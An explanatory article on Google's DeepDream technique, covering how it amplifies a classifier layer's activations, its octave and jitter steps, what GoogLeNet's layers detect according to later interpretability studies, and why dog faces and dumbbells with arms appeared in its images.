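# What DeepDream revealed about the features image classifiers learn

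## How does DeepDream change an image?

DeepDream alters a picture using an image classifier, a neural network that normally sorts photographs into categories. It changes the picture little by little so that a chosen part of the classifier responds to it more strongly. Birds and dog faces appear in clouds, and towers appear along horizons. The Google engineer Alexander Mordvintsev devised the method in May 2015 and published it the next month with his colleagues Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka. The pictures became an internet craze that summer, but *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) presented them as a research tool for seeing what a network had learned at each stage of its processing.

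### The network and its parts

The released DeepDream code uses GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), a classifier that Google researchers designed in 2014. It was trained on photos from ImageNet, a labelled collection whose competition version has 1,000 classes. The network takes in the colour values of an image's pixels and returns one score per class. It processes the image in a series of layers, each passing its output to the next.

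GoogLeNet is a convolutional network: each layer applies a set of pattern detectors, called channels, at every position in the image. A channel's output at one position is a number called an activation, and a larger number means a stronger response. DeepDream's default layer, inception_4c/output, is roughly midway through the network. It has 512 channels and one grid position for every 16 pixels of height and width, so a photograph of 575 by 1,024 pixels produces nearly 1.2 million activations there (36 × 64 × 512).

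The network's weights, millions of adjustable numbers that start out random, determine what a channel responds to. Training means running labelled photographs through the network, measuring how wrong the scores are, and adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Backpropagation computes those directions by working backward from the output, layer by layer.

DeepDream uses the same calculation to change the picture and leaves the trained weights unchanged. It carries the calculation back to the pixels to find how each colour value should change to make a layer respond more strongly, then adjusts the values accordingly. Training doesn't need this information about the pixels, so the released code first has to turn on an option to compute it.

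### Where the idea came from

Mordvintsev joined Google in 2014 and studied neural networks in the fifth of his working time that employees could spend on their own projects, according to Kate Vass Galerie's *The Art and Science of Alexander Mordvintsev*. His official job, in Zurich, was on SafeSearch, which keeps spam and pornography out of search results. He had already used an older classifier, AlexNet, to generate an image for each of 1,000 classes. He told Bailey (2019), in *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years*, that he woke from a nightmare one night and at 2:00 a.m. tried an experiment he had been considering for some time. He wanted a network to add detail to a real image, a task called super-resolution. The network added details, he said, "but not the ones I expected".

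The historian of science Arthur Miller gives a slightly different account in *DeepDream*. He writes that a noise in the apartment woke Mordvintsev just after midnight, and that Mordvintsev finished writing up the results at 2:00 a.m. Mordvintsev's own account seems more reliable. The date, May 18, is less doubtful because Miller and the gallery both give it, and the art platform Verse sells a picture that Mordvintsev rendered for the sixth anniversary, on May 18, 2021.

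The basic technique was six years old when DeepDream appeared. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, named it activation maximization. They took networks trained on handwritten digits and on small patches of natural photographs, picked one unit, and started from random pixels. They then used gradient ascent, repeatedly changing the pixels in the direction that most increased the unit's activation and rescaling the image after each step to keep its overall magnitude fixed. Nine random starts mostly ended in the same pattern. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to an ImageNet classifier and maximized the score of a whole class.

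Another Oxford project, by Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, set out to measure how much of a photograph survives in a layer's activations. They recorded the activations Φ₀ that a photograph produced, then searched from random noise for an image x whose own activations Φ(x) came close to the record:

minimize ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² + λR(x)

Here R(x) penalizes images that look unlike photographs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Only the image, x, varies in the formula. The network's weights stay fixed, as they do in every method in this line of work from 2009 on. Miller is therefore wrong to write that the Oxford team "adjusted the connections between the neurons" and that Mordvintsev's great idea was to hold the connections fixed and let the image change.

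DeepDream differs from Mahendran and Vedaldi's method mainly in its goal. They searched for an image that matched a stored response and stopped when they found one, whereas DeepDream amplifies whatever response the current image produces, with no target at which to stop. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) treats this as a separate category, "caricaturization", alongside inversion and activation maximization. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune's survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), classifies it as activation maximization applied to all the units of a layer at once. In a conversation that Bauman (2025) published as *Karl Sims & Alexander Mordvintsev on Merging Technology and Biology*, Mordvintsev called his contribution "quite small", saying that it gave the public access to things the field had already proven.

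### A single step

Two weeks after the first post, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *DeepDream*, released their code as a notebook for Caffe, a neural-network library. Google's *deepdream* repository still holds it, in read-only form since December 2023. The core of the notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, is two short functions. The inner one performs a single step:

1. Shift the image by a random amount, up to 32 pixels in each direction.
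2. Run the network forward as far as inception_4c/output and stop.
3. Set the gradient at that layer equal to the activations themselves.
4. Backpropagate to the pixels, which gives a gradient g with one value per pixel and colour.
5. Add 1.5 · g / mean|g| to the image.
6. Undo the shift and clip the colour values to the range from 0 to 255.

Step 3 is where DeepDream gets its character. Write a for the full list of activations in the layer. The quantity that the step increases is ½‖a‖², half the sum of the squared activations, and the derivative of that sum with respect to any one activation is the activation itself. That is why the code can simply copy the activations into the place where the gradient belongs. (The notebook's text speaks of maximizing the L2 norm, ‖a‖, without the square. Its gradient points the same way, and step 5 removes the difference in length.)

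Squaring the activations gives strong responses most of the influence over the image. A detector with an activation of 10 has ten times as much influence on the pixels as a detector at 1, and a detector at 0 has none. Mordvintsev and colleagues phrase the instruction as "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" In their example, a cloud looks slightly like a bird. A step makes it look more like a bird, so the bird detectors respond more strongly and have more influence on the next step. Every step changes the image by the same average amount, so weaker patterns lose influence as the strongest ones gain it.

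Google's current TensorFlow tutorial, *DeepDream*, maximizes the average activation without squaring the activations first, so strengthening a faint response counts as much as strengthening a strong one by the same amount. The results look similar enough that both methods are called DeepDream.

The division in step 5 makes colour values change by 1.5 grey levels per step on average, before clipping, though individual pixels can change much more. Without the division, a user would need to find a new step size for each layer, because gradients at different layers can differ enormously in scale. The steps do not get smaller as the picture changes, so the process has no natural end, and the user controls how far the transformation goes by choosing the number of steps.

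The random shift, or jitter, suppresses a kind of noise that comes from the network's construction. Convolutional networks shrink their maps partly by skipping positions and partly by pooling, which keeps one number from each small neighbourhood. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, trace checkerboard patterns in the gradient to these operations. If the image didn't move, the checkerboard would fall on the same pixels at every step and build up. Jitter moves the checkerboard to different pixels, so much of it cancels out, while a pattern that activates a detector wherever it appears continues to grow. Pixels pushed off one edge reenter at the opposite edge, so nothing is lost when the code moves the image back.

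Clipping only keeps the colours displayable. The notebook has no penalty term, such as Mahendran and Vedaldi's R(x), to discourage unnatural images. A DeepDream image still looks partly like a photograph mostly because it began as one and the program takes few steps.

### Octaves

A detector covers a fixed number of pixels, whatever the size of the image. Running the ascent only at full size would therefore cover a large photograph with small patterns of about equal size. TensorFlow's tutorial lists this among the faults of a single-scale run, along with noise and low resolution. To address it, the notebook's outer function runs the ascent at several image sizes, which Mordvintsev called octaves. By default, it uses four octaves, each 1.4 times as large as the one before, and takes 10 steps at each.

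The notebook's own example is a photograph of a cloudy sky, 575 pixels high and 1,024 wide. The code shrinks it three times and then works upward from the smallest copy:

| Octave | Image size in pixels | Steps | Final width of a pattern that forms 100 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 × 373 | 10 | about 275 |
| 2 | 294 × 522 | 10 | about 196 |
| 3 | 411 × 731 | 10 | about 140 |
| 4 | 575 × 1,024 | 10 | 100 |

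A pattern 100 pixels wide takes up more than a quarter of the smallest copy's width, and it keeps that share as the picture grows. A 100-pixel pattern added at full size takes up only a tenth of the width. The smallest copy is also closest in size to the 224 by 224 pixel images the network trained on.

Between octaves, the code subtracts the shrunken original from the altered image, leaving only the changes, which are labeled "detail" in the code. It enlarges this detail, adds it to the next larger copy of the original, and starts the next 10 steps from the sum. Enlargement therefore blurs the added patterns but not the photograph, and the steps at the new size then draw finer structure over those patterns. By the fourth octave, a head that formed in the first is too big for the same detectors to cover. They respond to pieces of it instead, so smaller creatures can grow inside larger ones.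 This process produces the fractal properties that Miller describes in the early images.

The process takes 40 steps. At 1.5 grey levels a step, the average colour value can shift by at most about 60 levels from its starting point, on a scale of 255, and only if every step moves it in the same direction.

### Zoom loops and guide images

In the notebook, the program also runs repeatedly on its own output. It runs all four octaves, saves the result as a frame, crops away 5 percent of the height and width, enlarges the rest to full size and starts again, for 100 frames. *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* describes the result as an endless stream of impressions in which "the original image becomes irrelevant". By the last frame, the program has taken 4,000 steps, and the visible area corresponds to a strip about six pixels wide in the original sky. Some patterns recur whatever the starting image, and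 the notebook's text compares them to basins of attraction, states toward which a process drifts from many directions. Random noise also works as a starting image.

A second variation steers the patterns with another picture, the "guide", which in the example is a photograph of flowers. The code records the guide's activations at an earlier layer, inception_3b/output. For each position in the image being altered, it compares the activations of all channels with those at every position in the guide, using the dot product, which is large when the same channels are active in both. It then uses the guide's activations from the best match in step 3, instead of the image's own. If the best match for a patch of sky is a petal, the patch becomes more petal-like. This variation changes the quantity the ascent increases but leaves the network unchanged.

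### Pictures of a class

The *Inceptionism* post also contains class visualizations, which later accounts often confuse with DeepDream images. To make one, the experimenter chooses a class, such as "banana", then starts from noise and changes the image until the network's score for that class is high. The well-known pictures of dumbbells with arms attached were made this way. Layer amplification, the DeepDream procedure proper, starts instead from a photograph, and the photograph and the choice of layer determine which patterns grow.

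Simonyan and colleagues give the simplest version. They look for the image I that maximizes

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S(I) is the class score and the second term penalizes extreme pixel values. They began from a uniform image and used the raw score, before the network's final operation, softmax, converts the scores of all classes into probabilities that add up to one. Maximizing the probability worked poorly. Their explanation is that a probability can rise because the competing classes fall, without the image becoming any more like the class in question. Olah and colleagues also got better pictures from raw scores, but suggest another possible reason, that softmax is simply harder to optimize through.

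The penalty on extreme values is a weak constraint, and some constraint is essential. Without one, Nguyen and colleagues started from random pixels and raised the "bell pepper" score of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. The network classified the resulting image as a bell pepper, but to a person it looks like coloured static. The static is high-frequency noise, meaning that its values jump from one pixel to the next. Gradient ascent can change each pixel independently, so many tiny, uncoordinated changes can add up to a high score without forming any shape. The checkerboards in the gradient add to this noise. Olah and colleagues say the causes of the noise are not fully understood.

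Mordvintsev and colleagues found the same with their banana, and got recognizable images only after imposing a prior, which required the image to share some statistics with natural photographs, such as the tendency of neighbouring pixels to be similar. Their post gives few details. According to Olah and colleagues, one prior tried in the 2015 work on classes was a Gaussian mixture model, which here describes the statistics of small patches in real photographs. The released notebook has no code for any of this, so a reader can use it to make dreamed skies but would have to reconstruct the procedure behind the dumbbells.

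In 2016 Mordvintsev found a way to reduce the noise in fewer steps, which he described in a second notebook that the GitHub user izgzhen (2018) reposted as *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*. He reasoned that a smoothness penalty takes many steps because it blurs the image slightly at each one so that the coarse structure can catch up with the fine. He strengthened the coarse part of the gradient instead. His code splits the gradient into five bands, from fine grain to broad shapes, scales each band to the same strength and adds them together again before changing the image. Ten steps per octave were then enough to produce smooth, colourful pictures of what a single channel responds to.

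Whether this rescaling of the gradient counts as a prior is debatable. Olah and colleagues point out that it does not move the peaks the ascent climbs toward, though it can change which one the ascent reaches. High frequencies can still build up if the gradient consistently reinforces them. Mordvintsev left this rescaling out of the DeepDream routine in the same notebook. That routine still divides the whole gradient by mean|g|, as in 2015.

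## What do the layers of the network respond to?

### From strokes to animals

The pictures depend heavily on which layer DeepDream amplifies. Amplifying low layers produces strokes and simple ornamental patterns, while amplifying higher ones produces eyes, animals and buildings. Mordvintsev and colleagues wrote that the technique therefore offers "a qualitative sense of the level of abstraction" that a layer has reached.

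The released notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, runs the same sky photo through the same network twice and changes only the layer. With inception_4c/output, complex shapes appear in the clouds. With inception_3b/5x5_reduce, an earlier layer, the sky has enhanced edges and textures and looks a little like an impressionist painting.

The pictures in the original post are harder to compare, because many came from a second GoogLeNet, trained at MIT on photographs of places. If one picture shows a building and another a dog, the difference may come more from the training photos than from the layer. Even in the notebook's pair, depth isn't the only difference, because the 5x5_reduce stage is an internal step of layer 3b with only 32 channels, while 4c has 512.

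Deeper layers respond to more complex features partly because each layer combines the results of earlier ones. A channel in the first layer computes a weighted sum of nearby colour values, which is enough to detect an edge or a contrast between two colours. Channels in the next layers compute weighted sums of those results, so short edges can combine into a curve, curves into a small circle, and a circle with the right surroundings into an eye. Google's 2017 announcement of *Feature Visualization* gives the sequence as edges, textures, patterns and parts of objects.

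Layers also differ in how large an area of the image their detectors can respond to. GoogLeNet's filter sizes limit a detector at 3b/5x5_reduce to a square 59 pixels wide, which has room for an eye or a patch of fur but seldom for a whole animal. A detector at 4c can respond to a square 299 pixels wide, larger than the 224-pixel training image, though the pixels near the middle affect it most.

### Which detector made the pattern?

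DeepDream amplifies all of a layer's channels at once, so the finished picture does not show which channel produced a given eye or feather. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) contrasts what individual neurons do with what is "interesting to the network", which is all that DeepDream shows.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had drawn that distinction formally the year before. In *Feature Visualization* they sort the possible objectives by how much of the network each one covers. Here x and y are a position in the layer's grid and z is a channel:

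| Objective | Quantity to increase | Subject of the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | activation at (x, y, z) | one detector at one position |
| Channel | activations of z at all positions | one detector across the image |
| Layer (DeepDream) | squared activations of all channels at all positions | whatever the layer already responds to |
| Class | score for one class, before softmax | one output category |

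*Feature Visualization — Appendix* shows a picture for every channel in layers 3a to 5b, made with the channel objective, and describes how the pictures change between layers. The pictures for 3a and 3b show very local textures. Those for 4a, which follows a pooling step, are markedly more complex and include dog eyes, bookshelves and birds. In 4b, a tree detector's picture includes sky and ground around the tree. Layer 4c, DeepDream's default, has detectors for wheels, palm trees, houses and dogs on leashes, and 4d has one for a particular kind of animal snout.

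The pictures get harder to read from layer 4d onward. Some channels in 4d and 4e respond to several things at once, such as sombreros and satellite dishes. Channels in 5a still have quite specific subjects, including candles and traffic lights, but those in 5b mostly yield "nonsensical collages". The pictures are therefore easiest to read around the middle of the network, although the final layers are closest to the classification. This may partly explain why 4c produces such good DeepDream images.

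Even a readable picture of one channel can mislead. When Olah and colleagues optimized a single image for channel 143 of layer 4a (mixed4a in their notation), they got two eyes and downward-curving edges, and the channel looked like a detector for the top of a dog's head. They then optimized several images together and added a term that rewards differences between them. For each image, the term uses a table of how strongly every pair of channels is active in the same places:

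G_ij = Σ a_i(x, y) · a_j(x, y), summed over all positions

The penalty is larger when two images' tables are more alike. Some of the resulting images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upward. The channel mostly responded to the texture of fur. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon that activated the channel because its colour and texture were close to dog fur. It is necessary to check the photographs because the penalty can itself add unrelated details, such as eyes, to an image.

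Separate detectors for fur and for eyes, active side by side, could therefore produce much of a dog's head that DeepDream adds to a cloud, even without a dog-head detector.

### Counting the detectors

Judging pictures by eye leaves open how general the progression is. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested it by matching channels against labelled photographs. Their dataset, Broden, covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, with most labels drawn pixel by pixel. For each channel, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions in the whole dataset and marked the regions above that level. They then compared those regions with the regions labelled for each concept:

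IoU = area in both regions / area in either region

Intersection over union (IoU) equals 1 when the regions coincide. A channel counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if its IoU with that concept was above 0.04.

They also checked the results with people. Human raters had described what the channels of one AlexNet, trained on a collection of scene photographs called Places205, seemed to respond to, and further raters judged whether each description fitted. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, sorted the channels with accepted descriptions by type. Grouping their types into two gives this picture (the few remaining channels respond to materials):

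| Layer | Channels with an accepted description | Colour or texture | Part, object or scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 55 (96%) | 2 (4%) |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 98 (78%) | 26 (21%) |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 108 (44%) | 137 (55%) |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 91 (35%) | 158 (61%) |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 35 (18%) | 151 (78%) |

The shift from texture detectors to object detectors is large and continues in the same direction at every layer, but it is gradual. Object detectors are already common in the third layer, and texture detectors remain in the last. Zhou and colleagues also applied the automatic method to GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-152, all trained on scenes, and found more object and scene detectors at higher layers in each network.

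The automatic labels are least reliable at the bottom of the network. Raters accepted 37 percent of them in conv1 and 71 percent in conv5. For example, the best-matching label for one channel in GoogLeNet's layer 3b is "cat", but the channel appears to detect whiskers that point left.

Another experiment in *Network Dissection* shows a limit of DeepDream's objective. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of conv5, replacing each channel with a blend of all 256. Later layers can undo the rotation exactly, so the network classifies images as well as before, but the number of distinct concepts that matched a single channel fell by 80 percent. A rotation doesn't change the length of a vector, so DeepDream's ½‖a‖² stays the same for every image. DeepDream would therefore produce identical pictures from the original and rotated networks, which means its pictures can't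 show whether a layer's individual channels match concepts.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes the matching itself. The threshold of 4 percent overlap is low, yet few channels reach it, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any channel. Overlap also does not establish that the network uses a channel for the concept it matches.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues examined a VGG-16 trained to recognize 365 kinds of scene, with no airplane label in the training data. One channel in its last convolutional layer overlapped with airplanes at an IoU of only 9 percent. Yet a simple threshold on the channel's activation separated airplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6 percent accuracy, so a channel with low overlap can evidently still be a useful detector.

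The researchers also switched off the 20 channels, out of 512, that mattered most for "ski resort". The network's accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4 to 53.5 percent, where guessing would give 50, while its accuracy over all scenes barely changed. The four most important of those channels detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, so the network does rely on detectors of this kind. The same study found the progression from parts to wholes within a few layers. Channels in the last layer matched 51 classes of object and 22 kinds of part, compared with 28 classes of object and 25 kinds of part two layers earlier.

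### Curves that no single channel detects

Individual channels correspond to concepts more often than chance would predict, but some channels respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has channels by using a combination of channels for each feature. If so, looking at one channel at a time would miss some features and mix others together.

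Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for such combinations in GoogLeNet's first five layers with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, small network that approximates the activations x at one position as a sum of learned directions:

x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) · d_i

Here b is a constant, each d_i is a direction (a fixed mix of channels), and f_i(x) is the strength of feature i. Training penalizes active features, so only a few are above zero at any one position.

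Curve detectors were a good test case because researchers had already studied them closely. Each known detector is a channel that responds to curves in one orientation, but these channels didn't cover every orientation. Gorton tested the network with artificial curves at many angles and radii. She found features that filled several of the gaps, which showed that the network detected those curves even though no single channel was devoted to them.

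The method also split channels that mix several features. Channel 359 of layer 3b, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, split mainly into one feature for each orientation and a third for both. When Gorton increased the penalty on active features, the third weakened and the other two grew stronger, which suggests that the third was an artifact of the method. Another channel, which responds to boundaries with fur on one side, split into a general boundary feature and one specific to fur. Gorton presents these as examples from an early study, without a systematic count. They do not change the order of the hierarchy, but they mean that a list of a layer's channels leaves out some of what the layer detects.

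### Vision transformers

Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and use an operation called attention to combine information from all the patches, even in the first layer. The area of the image that a detector responds to therefore doesn't have to grow with depth as it does in GoogLeNet. If simple features still come first in vision transformers, the growing area can't fully explain why they come first in GoogLeNet.

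*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) labelled about 6,600 sparse-autoencoder features by hand across the layers of three transformers and found that colours and lines dominate the early layers, while objects become more prominent later. The second layer of one model has curve detectors that together cover all angles. Some early features depend on how the image is divided into patches. One detector for L-shaped corners responds when the corner fits the patch grid but not when it falls across several patches. Raters found the middle layers harder to interpret than the early and late ones, because features there can stand for things like the gap between two objects or a vanishing point.

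Optimized pictures show a similar progression from simple to complex features. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), Zhu and Cangelosi got dots, lines and stripes from the first two layers of a transformer, and complex patterns spanning the image by the fifth. The transformer's pictures were more diffuse than those from three convolutional networks. In *VisualScratchpad* (2026), the features of a 24-layer transformer progress from colours and simple textures to objects and then whole scenes.

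Probes, small models trained to read one property from a layer's activations, don't require anyone to interpret a picture. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) used them on a 12-layer transformer and found that object boundaries were easiest to read at layer 5 and distance from the camera at layer 8. Both were harder to read at layer 12. The paper interprets this as the network discarding geometry in favour of the class, which would mean that later layers lose some information as well as gaining it.

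*Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) examined how categories are represented across the layers of DINOv2, a 40-layer transformer trained without labels. At layer 24, most features responded either to a single ImageNet class or to many dissimilar ones. By layer 36, 90 features each covered every class in a natural group, such as whales or woodwind instruments. The study looked only at the class token, a summary vector that the model carries alongside the image patches. In the early layers, this token held almost no information about the image, though the patches may already have held a good deal.

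### Making images with a network that only tells them apart

Another surprise reported in the 2015 post was that a network trained only to distinguish images holds "quite a bit of the information needed to generate images too". The evidence was the class pictures, but these also depended on a natural-image prior, which raises the question of how much of each picture comes from the network and how much from the prior.

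Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, give a fairly clear answer for CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. CLIP converts each image and each caption into an embedding, here a list of 512 numbers. Fort and Whitaker wrote a caption, such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland", and used gradient ascent to change an image so that its embedding moved closer to the caption's. They did not train an image generator.

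Their main change is to run the ascent on a stack of images, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224, which are all enlarged to full size and added together to make the picture. Adjusting a coarse image changes many pixels in the picture at once, so broad shapes can form as easily as fine grain. All the sizes change together, whereas DeepDream's octaves run one after another. The method also uses jitter and adds noise to the pixels.

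Ascent on the pixels alone produced noise-like patterns. Random shifts, added noise and using three CLIP models at once brought some structure, and the stack then made the picture coherent. The stack contains no photographs, so it can only contribute a general bias toward the statistics of natural images. The volcanoes, and the architecture in pictures of Cambridge on a winter night, must have come from CLIP.

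This supports the 2015 claim, with some reservations. CLIP learned from captions, which carry far more detail than GoogLeNet's 1,000 labels. Some CLIP models made poor pictures for no obvious reason. Fort and Whitaker also had to steer the ascent away from the phrase "Optical Character Recognition", because the ascent otherwise tended to write the caption's content into the picture as text. An embedding also reduces 150,528 colour values to 512 numbers, so many images, including some that look like noise, have nearly the same embedding. The model can therefore supply a picture's content without ensuring that the picture looks natural.

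Networks trained without captions also learn recognizable features. In *Playing with Vision Embeddings*, Jensen (2026) used a small version of DINOv3, which learned from images alone and represents each one as an embedding of 384 numbers. He optimized new images to match the embedding of an alpine photo, and they showed mountains, snow and a lake. He also used a sparse autoencoder to find about 12,000 directions in the embedding space and made pictures of them. Combining the directions for corn kernels and a triumphal arch produced an arch made of kernels.

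The generated scenes have stronger colours and contrast than the originals, and they misplace or duplicate objects. Jensen attributes much of this to how he generates the images. The model's training may also contribute. DINOv3 learned to give similar embeddings to different crops of the same photo, so an embedding need not record exactly where each object is in the frame.

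## Why did dogs appear everywhere, and why did dumbbells come with arms?

DeepDream can strengthen only the patterns that a network has learned to detect, so its pictures reflect the photographs the network was trained on. The two famous examples are dog faces in pictures of almost anything and dumbbells with arms attached. The dogs come from layer amplification, so they are evidence about the whole range of patterns a layer detects. Mordvintsev and colleagues made the dumbbells as class visualizations, so the arms are evidence about what counts toward a single class.

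### A hundred and twenty breeds

When Bailey asked why so many pictures had dog faces, Mordvintsev pointed to the training data. ImageNet has 120 categories of dog breed, and a network trained on it uses much of its capacity to recognize them. That count comes from the competition's organizers, in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Miller gives the number as 118, possibly because that count leaves out some of the wild dogs on the organizers' class list, such as the dingo and the dhole.

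The ImageNet competition's organizers included the dog breeds deliberately. For the first competition, in 2010, they drew classes at random from ImageNet's categories and removed the obscure ones by hand. In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test whether programs could tell very similar things apart. PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark, had a single class for dogs.

In 2015 Mordvintsev and colleagues gave the broader explanation that their network "was trained mostly on images of animals". This overstates the share of animals in the competition version of ImageNet, where roughly 400 of the 1,000 classes are animals and most of the others are objects such as abacuses, accordions and ambulances. Dog breeds make up 12 percent of the classes and about the same share of the 1.28 million training photographs.

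How often dogs turn up in DeepDream images depends not only on that share but on how many detectors respond to dogs, which in turn depends on how hard the classes are to separate. *Fine-grained Categorization* (2013), which describes an entry in the 2012 dog-breed task, notes that different breeds of husky can look nearly alike, while dogs of the same breed can look quite different. A network might recognize broccoli from its colour and texture, but to separate 120 breeds it has to pick up small differences in ears, snouts, eyes and coats, because training penalizes every confusion between two breeds.

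GoogLeNet became good at telling similar kinds apart, such as breeds of dog or species of bird. Russakovsky and colleagues compared its errors with those of a trained human annotator on 1,500 test photographs, with five guesses allowed for each. The annotator had a lower overall error rate, 5.1 percent against GoogLeNet's 6.8 percent. But confusions between similar kinds made up 37 percent of the annotator's errors and only 7 percent of GoogLeNet's. This fits Mordvintsev's explanation, although counting the network's dog detectors would test it more directly.

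### From a faint resemblance to a face

The more dog detectors a network has, the more likely it is that some patch of cloud will slightly activate one of them. DeepDream's feedback then makes the patch look more like what that detector responds to. As two dark spots become more like eyes, detectors that respond to eyes together with fur or a snout also become more active and add their own patterns. A dog's face activates many detectors at once, so it adds more to DeepDream's total activation than a shape that only a few detectors respond to.

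Miller writes that in his first experiment, Mordvintsev took a photograph of a cat and a beagle and gave the network only the part with the cat. The resulting animal had two sets of eyes on its head, another on its haunches, and doglike features all over its body. Miller attributes this to the network having trained on more images of dogs than of cats. A couple of spiders also appeared in the background, and ImageNet has several classes of spider.

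The starting photograph also affects what appears. Mordvintsev and colleagues found that horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, while birds and insects appeared among leaves. To remove this influence, they started some pictures from random noise, using a GoogLeNet trained on MIT's Places photographs.

This network has the same design as the ImageNet one, so differences between their pictures should come mainly from the training data. Bailey, paraphrasing Mordvintsev, reports that the Places pictures tend to show architecture and landscapes, while the ImageNet ones tend to show dogs and birds. The comparison is informal because it relies on pictures that people chose to publish, but that selection alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Anyone can now repeat the comparison in the Old Models Foundation's online archive of image generators, which offers DeepDream with either kind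 of network.

The artist Mario Klingemann got a similar result after training a network on album covers, with skulls as one of the categories. He told Bailey that he did this to get out of "PuppySlug territory". When he ran DeepDream on the network, it tended to turn any face into a skull.

The pictures depend on more than the training data. In the terms of *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, the dogs have a wide basin of attraction, meaning that many different images lead to them. The width of that basin depends on the procedure as well as the network. A guide image changes the patterns without any new training, and Klingemann got unusual textures by switching off selected activations. Mordvintsev told Bailey that the same network could produce "a beautiful universe of patterns" for someone more selective about what to amplify. A stronger claim, made in 2026, is that the optimization itself drifts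 toward dogs.

### What the dumbbell picture shows

Mordvintsev and colleagues used dumbbells to show how visualization can reveal a network's mistake. A network should learn what is essential to an object and ignore the rest. A fork, for example, needs a handle and two to four tines, but can be any colour. Their post shows four pictures of what "one neural net we designed" had learned about dumbbells, without identifying the network as GoogLeNet. All four contain dumbbells, along with parts of what they call a muscular weightlifter. They concluded that the network had "failed to completely distill the essence of a dumbbell" and guessed at the reason: "Maybe it's never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it."

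The conclusion is better supported than the guess. Let S(x) be the dumbbell score of an image x, and let a be the change that adds an arm. Gradient ascent keeps changes that raise the score, so an arm in the finished picture suggests that

S(x + a) > S(x)

The network treats an arm as evidence for a dumbbell, but it can classify an armless dumbbell correctly as long as S(x) is higher than the scores of the other 999 classes. Suppose a dumbbell alone scores 15, the next-best class scores 9, and an arm adds 1. Gradient ascent will still tend to add the arm, because it keeps raising the score after the classification is settled. The picture would look much the same if the arm added 10 and the network failed without it, so the picture can't show whether arms are necessary, how much they add to the score, or how often the network misses dumbbells that nobody is holding.

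The arms could also have come from the natural-image prior. This is unlikely if the prior was as simple as the post's one example, a rule that neighbouring pixels should be similar, because that rule contains no information about arms. But a prior learned from whole photographs, such as an image generator trained on many pictures of people lifting weights, could add an arm even if the classifier did not use arms to recognise dumbbells.

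### Testing the arms

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested the arms on a classifier's response to real photographs, where no prior could interfere. Their method, TCAV, works as follows:

1. Collect pictures of a concept, such as arms, and a contrasting set of pictures. For the dumbbell test, they took 30 pictures of each concept from an image search engine.
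2. Record one layer's activations for both sets and train a linear classifier to separate them. The direction v, perpendicular to the boundary, points toward "more arm".
3. For each photograph in the dumbbell class, calculate whether the dumbbell score would rise if the layer's activations moved slightly in direction v.
4. Report the fraction of photographs for which it would rise.

They repeated the training many times, typically 500, and discarded concepts with inconsistent results. Arms mattered more to the dumbbell class than the other concepts they tried. They studied GoogLeNet and a successor, Inception V3, but did not specify which one gave the dumbbell result.

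To check the method, Kim and colleagues trained networks on photographs with captions written into the image, some of them wrong. The networks' accuracy on photographs without captions showed whether they had relied on the caption or the object. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. *FastCAV* (2025) repeated the test on GoogLeNet for other classes, using a faster way to find v, and its results agreed with the originals. For example, red was again the most important of the colours tested for fire engines.

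TCAV is good evidence that the network uses arms to recognize dumbbells, but it doesn't show how much arms affect its classifications. The TCAV score measures only the direction of the effect, so arms would get the highest possible score even if they raised the network's dumbbell output only slightly in every photograph. It would help to know what share of ImageNet's dumbbell photographs include an arm and how accurately the network classifies dumbbells without one, but a brief search found neither figure.

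*SpurLens* (2025) comes closer to the second measurement, though for newer models that handle both images and text. It used GPT-4 to list 32 things that might accompany the object in each of 100 ImageNet classes, then compared how well five models recognized the object in photographs with and without each companion. For dumbbells, each model's largest gap was between 6 and 12.7 percentage points. With 50 photographs per group, 6 points is only three photographs, and picking the largest of 32 gaps favours chance results. The companions with the largest gaps included yoga blocks and kettlebells but not arms, although one was a fitness tracker, which people usually wear on the wrist.

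### How common are such companions?

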